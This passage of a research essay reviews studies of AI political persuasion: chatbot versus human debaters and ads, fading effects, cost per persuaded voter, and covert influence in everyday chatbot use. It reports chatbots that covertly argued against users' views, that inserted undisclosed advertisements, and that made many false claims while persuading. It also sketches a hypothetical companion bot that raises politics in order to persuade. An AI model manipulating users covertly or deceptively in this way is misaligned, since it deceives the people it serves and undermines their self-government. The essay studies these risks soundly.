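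Chen, Kalla and Le object that a ban on facts might simply make a model worse at everything. They also tested the instruction that had worked so well in the 2025 study and found no overall benefit. It raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, measured as a change in the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. In the transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, while urging people to take a concrete action had the strongest association. That last result is hard to interpret, since a chatbot may suggest writing to a politician because the person has already started to agree.

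The number of claims is still the best explanation for AI's lead over humans in typed conversation, because it fits the results for humans, ordinary AI and slowed-down AI. But adding more facts might not make every model more persuasive, because some may already be using as many as people can take in.

### Training, size and personal data

Persuasiveness does not seem to come mainly from size, so the best persuaders may not be limited to the few companies with the largest models. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after that training.

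The researchers also tried training for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped the leading commercial models much less. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference.

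A cheap method like this weakens the argument that only the richest organisations would have strong persuasive AI. It also means a company can't prevent misuse just by restricting its own model, because someone can build a comparably persuasive one from a free model.

Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalisation did not make their chatbots significantly less persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Floridi's prediction of "hypersuasion" relies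 partly on AI's ability to fit a message to its audience, and that part of the prediction has little support so far.

This evidence is limited, though, because even a chatbot given no background information about someone can respond to what they say, so the comparison is between some tailoring and a little more. Demographic facts are also a poor substitute for what a companion bot might learn over months of private conversation.

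Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. This contradicts the much larger British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found conversation clearly more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

The estimated maximum effect, from combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data, was a shift of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were false.

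### Voters, candidates and advertisements

Opinions on policy proposals are fairly easy to change, because many people have never thought much about them. Opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change, and in the United States they were. Two months before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for Donald Trump. The two groups ended up only 2.9 points apart. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that Trump's supporters moved 3.9 points towards Harris when the conversation was about policy, and Harris's supporters moved 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is still about four times the effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

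A referee pointed out in the review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the study, that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded little. But a few people changed their stated vote. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her.

The larger figures from Canada and Poland need some care because they compare people who heard opposite cases. Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, were 9.8 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the chatbot arguing the opposite case. They were 7.2 points more likely to say so than before the conversation. The comparison between chatbots is the fairer experiment, but a campaign would care more about the 7.2-point change.

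The effect was even larger on a less familiar question. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views, those who heard opposite sides ended up almost 23 points apart. The sample is small, but the contrast with the presidential race suggests that persuasion is easiest when people know and care least about the question.

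Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study. Knowing this did not make them immune, though volunteers may be easier to persuade than other people.

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from older experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Others discussed the subject with one of four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

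A second comparison, on the minimum wage, failed because the survey showed a blank page instead of the video advertisement. The researchers substituted an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. That gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

These comparisons show that a conversation persuades people more than a short video does, but a typical conversation also contained over 600 words from the chatbot and required much more of the participant. The video might well be more persuasive per minute. A comparison useful to a campaign would also include the cost of getting someone into the conversation.

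Chen, Kalla and Le also found that, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, followed by GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4. All of them were more effective when they argued for the liberal side of the two issues. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the models, the issues or the people, because participants always faced an argument against their existing view.

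### Getting people to give money

People can express a new opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so for their fourth experiment in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding how much to donate, participants talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated.

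The canvassers were well suited to the task because they came from AppcoUK, which had raised over £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI, a version of Claude instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People who talked to the AI were more likely to donate, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

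So AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers. But the stakes were tiny. Participants were giving away part of a pound they had just received, which is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment, let alone changing how they live.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone who had taken part. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, typically about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points.

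About four and a half months after the original conversation, people from that experiment received a new £1 bonus and the same choice about donating it. Neither talking to the AI nor talking to a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

Most of the persuasive effect measured in the experiments therefore disappears within a year. Earlier follow-ups found more of it remaining because they came sooner. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect was left after one month. Lin and colleagues found about a third left in the United States. Rand told AFP, in a report Vanguard carried, that social scientists relatively rarely find effects that last a month. But a month is short if the concern is a lasting loss of self-government.

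The small effect that remains is hard to explain if people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It also suggests that the effect fades more slowly over time. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found much more than that after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because it combines different studies and models, but some people seem to have changed their minds for good, or at least for a long time.

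How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the danger. A party that talks to voters in March cannot count on much of the effect lasting until November, so it would have to reach them just before the vote or keep talking to them. But if an official is persuaded to sign an order during the conversation, the damage is done even if they change their mind the following year.

Repeated conversations could also make up for some of the lost effect, especially if the effect that remains after the first few months hardly fades from then on. But the fifth conversation may well persuade people less than the first, particularly if the AI has already used its best arguments.

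### How much the alarmed arguments can assume

The results show that AI can change people's political opinions when they listen to it, which refutes the simplest sceptical position. In typed conversation it does so better than very good human persuaders, which is superpersuasion in a modest sense. Burtell and Woodside imagined an AI more persuasive than 99% of humans, and current systems have probably already passed that level on this narrow task. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from the spread of ability within each group that a new human persuader of the same kind would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI's average.

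These findings don't challenge Mercier's claim that mass persuasion nearly always fails, because the researchers paid people to take part. They are some evidence against his theory of vigilance, because people changed their minds for reasons that looked good but could not tell which of those reasons were false.

Even so, these results are far from showing that AI can make anyone believe anything. Slightly more than half of the people who had opposed a proposal still did not support it minutes after hearing the AI's best case. Expert debaters had also chosen the proposals because they expected to argue for them well, so an AI that can win people over to a defensible policy may be unable to persuade them of an indefensible one. AI moved Americans only a few points on Trump and Harris. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI persuaded people to believe in conspiracies.

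Future systems may be more persuasive, and nobody has found the limit. On the 2025 estimates, a model with a hundred times the computing power would gain only about three points from its size, but better training could add more. Some theories of communication imply a limit to how far anyone can persuade people, whatever the technology.

The more extreme predictions depend on something these experiments did not measure. Barnes's most demanding test, for example, requires people to come to trust an AI above all their other sources, and a 13-point shift in someone's view of a rail or housing policy does not show that kind of trust. Musk's prediction that many people will succumb in a single encounter has even less support, since most of the effect of a single encounter with today's systems is gone within a year.

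## The cost of getting people to listen

Researchers pay their participants to listen, but a campaign has to find its own listeners, most of whom have other things to do. Sceptics often put this point loosely, by saying that mass persuasion is hard. A more precise version of the attention objection has four steps:

1. How far a campaign changes a population depends on how many people pay attention to it, as well as on how much it moves each of them.
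2. AI has made persuaders better at moving people who are listening, but has done little to get people to listen.
3. Attention is scarce and expensive, and makes up most of the cost of persuading someone.
4. AI therefore gives campaigns only a modest advantage over the methods they already use.

The objection's conclusion is only about cost and scale, so it is compatible with AI out-arguing champion debaters. The objection works best against a campaign that openly approaches strangers, and it would fail if AI also turned out to be good at winning attention.

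### Competition for an audience

Ben Tappin, who helped run the experiments that set AI against debaters, argues for the first step in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. So an average message with a huge audience usually persuades more people than a highly persuasive message with a typical audience.

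Suppose one post moves its readers five times as far as a typical post does. If 1,000 people read the more persuasive post and 100,000 read the typical one, the typical post has twenty times the total effect. The gap between AI and human persuaders is smaller than fivefold. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people less than three times as far as random members of the public did, so a random member of the public with three times the audience would have a larger total effect.

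One weakness in the argument is that we can't infer much about what a new technology could achieve from the range of persuasiveness among existing messages. Another is that a campaign can't simply choose to reach a hundred times as many people. If its audience is more or less fixed, a more persuasive message is still worth having. Tappin's essay is also less reassuring than it may sound, because if exposure matters most, the people to worry about are those who already have an enormous audience, and some of them own AI systems.

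Large audiences are hard to win because people choose what to read and watch, and they tend to pick sources they trust, enjoy or already agree with. A newcomer has to compete with broadcasters, newspapers and influencers who have spent years building a following and are willing to point out a rival's mistakes. AI can write an article for almost nothing, but it can't give the article a reputation. People who want propaganda can already find plenty of it, so a large share of any extra may go to readers who already agree with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists the difficulty of reaching target audiences among several reasons to think commentators have exaggerated AI's effect on elections.

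Nyhan, Pan and colleagues reach a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI is everywhere, and AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. But they think AI could help actors with few resources produce content and monitor people, and that states that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into it.

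This is a forecast based on research into how people use media. It is more convincing for articles and videos, which compete with each other for attention, than for chatbots that people consult for their own reasons.

### The price of a conversation

Chen and colleagues went further than the other sceptics by buying some attention and working out what it cost.

A survey experiment with 5,198 people measured how much one conversation changes opinions. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The chatbot and the video were therefore about equally persuasive to people who paid attention. A lasting effect of 5 points means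 it takes about 20 conversations to win one additional supporter.

The researchers then ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with the bot. The ads cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the AI added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. Persuading one voter takes an estimated twenty such conversations, which cost about $74.

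Almost 99% of that money was spent on getting people to start typing, so even if the AI had been free, the cost per voter would have fallen by only a dollar.

Conversations were cheaper when a second set of advertisements offered people $1 to chat. The researchers spent $96.35 on the advertisements and $168 on gift cards, and got 102 conversations at $2.64 each, or $53 per persuaded voter. On Prolific, which supplied the survey participants, a conversation cost about $2.39, or $48 per persuaded voter.

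For the video, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. Political practitioners told them this was realistic for unskippable YouTube advertisements in the 2024 election. Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would survive outside a survey, so persuading one person would take 2,000 views and cost $100.

The chatbot looks cheaper, but a campaign would soon run out of people willing to talk to it. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them, just under 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. If a campaign showed the same advertisement to 130 million people, roughly half of American adults, it could expect about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

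At the prices in the trial, that would cost a little over $4 million, which a national campaign could easily afford. Its growth would be limited by people's interest rather than by money, because it would have approached half the country and found that about 99 people in 100 didn't want to talk.

The projection assumes a single round of advertising. A campaign could keep advertising for months and recruit people who ignored the first invitation, though probably with more difficulty. But the true figure could also be lower, because a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

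The word "votes" overstates the result here too, because the experiment measured support for a policy on college fees. That support might decide how someone votes in a referendum on the subject, but many people would support the policy and still vote for a candidate who opposes it.

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, though they thought this could change as the models improved and more people used them. The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 reaches the same conclusion. According to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), it estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter and reports 5,150 participants in the first experiment. The figure for traditional methods is still $100, so the assumption behind it probably hasn't changed.

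### How the comparison reverses

That assumption matters a great deal. The 1% was the lowest of the twelve experts' guesses, and the median was 14%. Chen and colleagues made no similar reduction for the chatbot and assumed it would work as well on someone who clicked an advertisement as on a paid participant.

A view costs 5 cents and a conversation costs $3.68, but both have the same 5-point effect before any reduction.

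| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest guess) | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% (median guess) | $7 | $526 |
| 60% (highest guess) | $1.70 | $123 |
| 100% (no reduction) | $1 | $74 |

The published comparison uses the highest cost in the video column, $100 per voter, and the lowest in the chatbot column, $74. With the median guess, the video costs about $7 per voter, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's cost even if the chatbot keeps its full effect. The chatbot is cheaper only if the video keeps less than about 1.4% of its effect, or about 2% for the cheaper conversations on Prolific.

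The price assumed for each view also made the video look expensive. Google's figures ranged from $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, far below the $50 that practitioners reported. At Google's prices, the video would cost between $5 and $16 per voter even if only 1% of its effect survived.

Chen and colleagues justified the low guess by pointing out that campaigns often have minimal effects in the real world and that experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. Joshua Kalla, one of the team, and David Broockman had previously analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections and found very little persuasion. A low guess for the video also makes AI look more dangerous by comparison. That is a sensible way to err when the conclusion is that AI is not much more dangerous, because the case for that conclusion is stronger if the video is really cheaper.

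It's also reasonable to discount the video's effect more than the chatbot's, because a campaign pays for a view even if no one is watching, and many people look at their phones until the advertisement ends. Someone who types a message to a chatbot is at least paying attention, and the $3.68 already includes the cost of everyone who scrolled past.

The assumption that the chatbot would lose none of its effect on Meta is much harder to defend. The typical survey participant took four turns and wrote nearly 100 words, whereas a single message counted as a conversation on Meta. If the paid trial had counted only people who sent at least two messages, its price per voter would have been about $73 rather than $53. Prolific users may also be easier to persuade, as the transcripts suggested. If the chatbot kept only half its effect, the $73 would rise to $147.

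Better models lower the price only to a limited extent. Chen, Kalla and Le later found that newer chatbots had about one and a half times the immediate effect of a real campaign advertisement on the same issue. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the price would fall from $74 to about $49. Without cheaper recruitment, a chatbot would need a lasting effect of more than 50 points, ten times what the researchers measured, to match a video at $7 per voter.

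The trials included only 55 conversations, too few to give precise prices. They can't establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements, and the more plausible assumptions suggest they are more expensive. The finding that getting people's attention accounts for nearly all of the cost is much more reliable, because it would still hold if the price of a conversation were several times higher or lower.

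### How people judge campaigns that use AI

An AI campaign might also annoy people by trying to get their attention. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this in a survey of 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade them.

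On seven-point scales, people in both countries rated outreach by an AI chatbot more than half a point less acceptable than outreach by a human. They also rated the organisation behind the chatbot about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. They saw the chatbot as a slightly greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, though an open intention to persuade had a much larger effect on this perceived threat.

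In both countries, however, the estimated effect of AI on people's willingness to take part was close to zero. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to AI, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward than arguing with a person. AI could therefore reach some people who wouldn't talk to a canvasser.

These answers are about an imagined encounter, and people are poor at predicting what they would do. Average willingness was only slightly below the middle of the scale, but about one in 80 people who saw the $1 offer on Meta started a conversation. The participants also answer surveys for money, which probably makes them more willing than most people to talk to a stranger's chatbot.

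The study is therefore weak evidence that the word "AI" drives listeners away, and better evidence that a campaign would damage its reputation by using AI. The damage might spread to other campaigns, since people who start avoiding campaigns will be harder for all of them to reach. But it depends on people knowing that they are dealing with an AI, so a campaign that hid this could avoid the damage until someone found out. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union are moving towards making campaigns disclose their use of AI.

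### Can AI win attention by itself?

People alarmed about AI persuasion can best answer the objection by disputing its second step. Chen and colleagues paid for attention by ordinary means and used AI only for the conversation that followed. An AI that also made people want to listen, or that spoke to them where they were already listening, could avoid most of the $3.63 cost.

The simplest way to lower the price of a conversation would be to write better invitations. An AI could produce thousands of versions of an advertisement and keep improving the ones people clicked on. Doubling the response rate would nearly halve the price. Matching a $7 video would take roughly a twelvefold improvement, assuming the new recruits were as persuadable as the old ones. Better wording alone seems unlikely to achieve that, particularly when rival advertisers can use the same tools. It may be more plausible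 for content that people enjoy, such as a funny video or a likeable character with political opinions.

*AI slop* is the common name for low-quality content that people mass-produce with AI. There is little evidence about how much political influence it has. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), the Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' record of a March 2026 meeting, describes how AI has drastically lowered the barriers to making synthetic text, images, audio and video. But the experts at the meeting were still proposing a research agenda to assess how significant slop is.

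A propagandist could also rely on volume. If AI can write 100,000 unpopular posts, they may not need a popular one. With 50 readers each, the unpopular posts would add up to five million exposures, as many as a major hit. This fits Tappin's argument, because total exposure is what matters, however the propagandist gets it. Chen and colleagues accept that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than the conversations they tested.

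*Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed propaganda site that used AI to significantly increase its output. Its articles remained as credible and persuasive as before. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce without making it worse. It doesn't establish that more people read the site, since the same readers may have had more articles to choose from. People don't have more time to read just because there are more posts, so if everyone floods the same feeds, the average post will get fewer readers.

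AI can also join discussions that already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, and that users summon chatbots into public arguments. People also report changing their political views in online discussions. A comment in a busy thread costs almost nothing to post, and many people may read it without replying.

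This seems to challenge the attention objection more seriously than better advertisements do, because the audience is already there and interested in the subject. But the large effects in experiments came from private conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A comment read in passing is more like a single written message, and other people in the thread can answer it. Someone might get drawn into a longer exchange with the bot, but few readers reply, so the audience for such exchanges is much smaller. There is much better evidence that AI has entered these discussions than that it changes minds there.

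Text messages may be the most practical route, because campaigns already have the phone numbers. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control* (2024) gives an estimate of 15 billion political texts in the United States in 2022, or about 50 for every phone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that volunteers already use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters, and that studies have found measurable effects on how voters behave. AI removes the need for volunteers. Campaigns in India and Brazil could do something similar through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which they already use heavily.

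Only about one in 86 of the 3 million AI-assisted texts that the Democratic firm described to CBS News led to a conversation. That is very close to the response rate for the $1 offer on Meta, although the firm may have been texting people who already leaned its way. At an assumed but plausible price of three cents per text, a conversation would cost about $2.60, which is also close to what Chen and colleagues paid. At that cost per conversation, texting would not make AI persuasion much cheaper than it was in their trials.

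The audience could be much bigger, though. If one in 86 of those 15 billion texts had started a conversation, there would have been about 175 million conversations, over 150 times as many as in the Meta projection. The real number would be far smaller, because the same people would get dozens of invitations and soon stop answering. But even a tenth of that would be 17 million conversations, enough to cast doubt on the idea that AI persuasion can't grow beyond a small audience.

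WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that it is difficult to find out how many campaigns are using generative AI to text voters. Some people in the industry expect AI's ability to answer voters' questions to transform campaigning, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* offers some support for both views. One of the people behind the start-up says that some voters are more inclined to reply and have longer conversations when they know they are texting an AI. This is an anecdote from someone with a product to sell, though it fits the finding that AI didn't reduce people's willingness to take part. The article also reports that many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, and that Apple and other companies now let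 people filter them out of their main inbox. Cheap AI conversations give campaigns a reason to send more texts, which will probably make each one less likely to get an answer.

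## Whether everyday use of AI gives it influence

Voters can ignore a campaign's texts, but hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every day unprompted. They use it for everything from product recommendations to romance, according to The Media Online's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026). Some also discuss politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these conversations can shift their views. The chatbot's operator doesn't have to pay the $3.63 that Chen and colleagues spent to start each conversation. The number of daily users is also well over a hundred times the 1.1 million conversations that Chen and colleagues projected for a national advertising campaign.

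Everyday use of AI is the best answer to the objection that attention limits persuasion, but it makes the argument depend on adoption instead. The number of users is no longer much of a limit. It is far less certain how often they discuss politics with AI and how much they rely on its answers.

### How much of the conversation is political

Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), a report by Princeton researchers, cites Pew Research for the lower figure and the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center for the higher one. Both figures count someone who once asked where to vote the same as someone who argues with a chatbot about tariffs every evening. The polls may also leave out the AI-written summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans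 say they see at least sometimes. These summaries reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot, though a summary is more like a single written message than a conversation.

Far fewer people ask AI how to vote. Before the British local elections of May 2026, one in seven voters said they were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). One in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask a chatbot for voting advice for the parliamentary election of October 2025.

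People also turn to chatbots for life advice and emotional support, and some treat them as companions or therapists. These uses are the most likely to build trust, but someone may talk to a virtual partner for two hours a night without ever discussing politics. Total time spent with AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it could persuade people politically.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

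The most direct test of the reply is an eight-week field experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski, which compared covert persuasion by a chatbot with an unmodified chatbot and with a single open conversation at the end. The covert chatbot waited for the economic policy to come up, then argued against the person's existing view of it. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

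The covert arguments shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the equivalent shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation was about eleven times as effective by one measure and 21 times by the other. Part of the difference is rounding, since a reported effect of 1 point could be anything from half a point to one and a half. The covert effect is also too small to measure well. If the 3,160 participants were split evenly into three groups of a little over a thousand, the margin of error would be up to about 0.09 standard deviations either way, and smaller if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers. The true effect could then be zero or perhaps three times the estimate, but not plausibly anywhere near 0.36.

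People in the field experiment were apparently about as easy to persuade as people in earlier studies, provided they took part in the argument, so stubbornness can't explain the result either. The 21 points from the open conversation are close to the 20 that Chen, Kalla and Le found when chatbots argued about college fees in a survey experiment.

### Why the effect was so small

The policy may seldom have come up, in which case covert persuasion might work well for someone who could find more occasions to use it. Or the policy may have come up fairly often and the chatbot's remarks made little impression, in which case covert persuasion may simply be a poor technique.

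Suppose a covert argument works as well as an open conversation and its effect doesn't fade. If about one participant in eleven received a single such argument in eight weeks, we'd expect an average shift of 0.034. Such a low rate is quite believable for one economic policy, because people who want help with a spreadsheet or a cover letter have no reason to bring the policy up.

Fading probably explains some of the gap, since the open conversation came last and a covert argument from the first week had nearly two months to wear off. In the large British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded by the same amount, the remaining shift would be 0.13 to 0.15, still about four times the covert effect.

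Being open about the intent to persuade might also change how well an argument works. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Among people told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase, and the data were about six and a half times as likely if the warning made no difference as if it made one. So knowing what was coming apparently didn't make people resist much more. If political arguments work the same way, hiding the intent to persuade helps mainly by reaching people who would otherwise have refused to have the argument, and helps very little once the argument has begun.

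In another condition, the same researchers told the AI to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer factual claims, with no detectable loss of effect. The AI was clearly less persuasive only when they told it not to use evidence and reasoned counterargument. The brevity result counts slightly against the theory that AI persuades by making more claims, at least for conspiracy beliefs. It also suggests that a covert argument could be fairly short and still work. But 588 words about one belief is much more than a chatbot can slip unnoticed into an answer about something else.

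Research on AI writing assistants gives better evidence that rarity was the main problem. *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a report by the news agency UNN, describes a *Science Advances* paper in which researchers from Cornell and several other universities asked 2,500 people to consult an AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had given the AI left-wing views on some issues and right-wing views on others. In both cases the writers' opinions moved towards the AI's position, and moved further than those of people who read similar suggestions as fixed text. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference.

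Participants in that experiment wanted help with a piece of writing, much as people do in everyday use, but the researchers had chosen the subject, so every participant saw the biased suggestions. A chatbot that is helping with another task can evidently change people's views if the task is about the issue. The comparison with the eight-week study is loose, because writing a paragraph in favour of a position may affect people more than reading a remark about it. Still, the two experiments together suggest that covert influence in the eight-week study failed mainly because the chatbot had too few opportunities to exert it.

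If so, people's unwillingness to spend time on politics limits persuasion even in a chatbot they use every day, because they may spend hours with it but almost none of that time thinking about the policy in question.

Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. That conclusion is well supported when someone hopes to change opinion on one policy by waiting for users to mention it. It also means that multiplying the effect of an assigned conversation by the number of people who use AI, a common shortcut in arguments that the danger is serious, is a mistake.

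### Ways to find more opportunities

The experimenters had their chatbot wait for the topic to come up, but a chatbot used for real persuasion could raise it first, as Burtell and Woodside's virtual partner does by asking what someone thought of a debate. Doing this regularly would create far more opportunities to persuade, but it would also be easier to detect, and users might get tired of it. A company that depends on people coming back has a commercial reason to keep its chatbot from repeatedly bringing up politics.

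A broader goal, such as damaging a political party, would also offer more chances to influence users. One economic policy rarely comes up, but questions about rent, petrol prices, schools and hospital waiting times all let a chatbot praise or blame a government. It is unknown whether several small nudges on different subjects would together change someone's opinion of the party, and people's views of well-known parties and candidates are harder to change than their views of policies.

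Even a very small effect adds up across a large audience. One percentage point of 100 million regular users is a million people, about 17 times the 57,000 that Chen and colleagues projected for a single national round of paid invitations. Given the margin of error, the true number could be anywhere from zero to three million, and changing someone's answer about an economic policy doesn't necessarily change their vote. But the cost per person would be close to nothing for whoever already ran the chatbot.

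Even if none of the covert effect faded, a chatbot would need about twenty months to achieve as much as one open conversation. If half of the accumulated effect faded during each eight-week period, the total would never rise much above 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Years of use would therefore matter a lot only if covert influence lasted unusually long, or if users' growing trust in the chatbot made each remark more persuasive. An eight-week experiment can't rule out either possibility.

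A stronger model that argues twice as well would have twice the effect at each opportunity to persuade, but those opportunities would still be rare unless it also got better at steering conversations. Better steering would be the more worrying improvement, and the contests between AI and debaters didn't test it, because both sides knew what the subject was.

A chatbot can also influence people through what it includes in an answer, without arguing for anything. Computer scientists writing in The Media Online described an experiment that tested this with advertising. They asked 179 people to complete everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that inserted undisclosed advertisements, and one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. Participants didn't know that the experiment was about advertising. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, the covert version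 might recommend a particular calorie-counting app as though the advice were impartial. Most participants didn't recognise the manipulation, and many said that the AI had affected their decisions.

Users create an opportunity for this kind of influence when they ask the AI a question. A person who asks for an app expects the AI to choose one for them. The political equivalent would be a request for the day's news, where the AI has to decide which stories to mention. Kalla and colleagues tested covert argument, so we can infer little from their result about the effect of leaving stories out. But the advertising study is small, and most people care much more about who governs them than about which app counts their calories, so we shouldn't assume that the same methods would work equally well on political opinions.

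The public record can't settle the matter either. Tadepalli argues that if AI campaign messages were changing minds, we would see a late swing that the polls had partly missed. This is a reasonable test for a burst of campaigning in the last few weeks before an election, but it wouldn't detect the influence of everyday use, because the polls would already reflect opinions that had changed slowly over a year.

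### Influence that nobody intended

An AI could also shift opinion without anyone intending it. The Princeton researchers looked for signs of this in ChatGPT just before the 2026 midterm elections. Many earlier studies had queried AI models directly, without the memory and other features that ordinary users have. The Princeton team instead recruited 160 people in five states with close Senate races and had them install a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much two answers differ by chance.

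Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer on a seven-point scale from favouring the Democrats to favouring the Republicans, without knowing which answers had used memory. Memory moved the answers very slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, according to CITP Blog. With memory on, an answer was at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time. The shift for Republicans alone was not statistically clear.

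The tilt came mostly from emphasis. The researchers found no substantial change in tone or in the politics of the websites ChatGPT cited. With memory on, 48% of answers to Democratic users named the Republican candidate first, compared with 56% with memory off. Memory made the largest difference to answers about local election news, such as what had happened at a particular rally, perhaps because those questions leave more freedom in deciding what to report.

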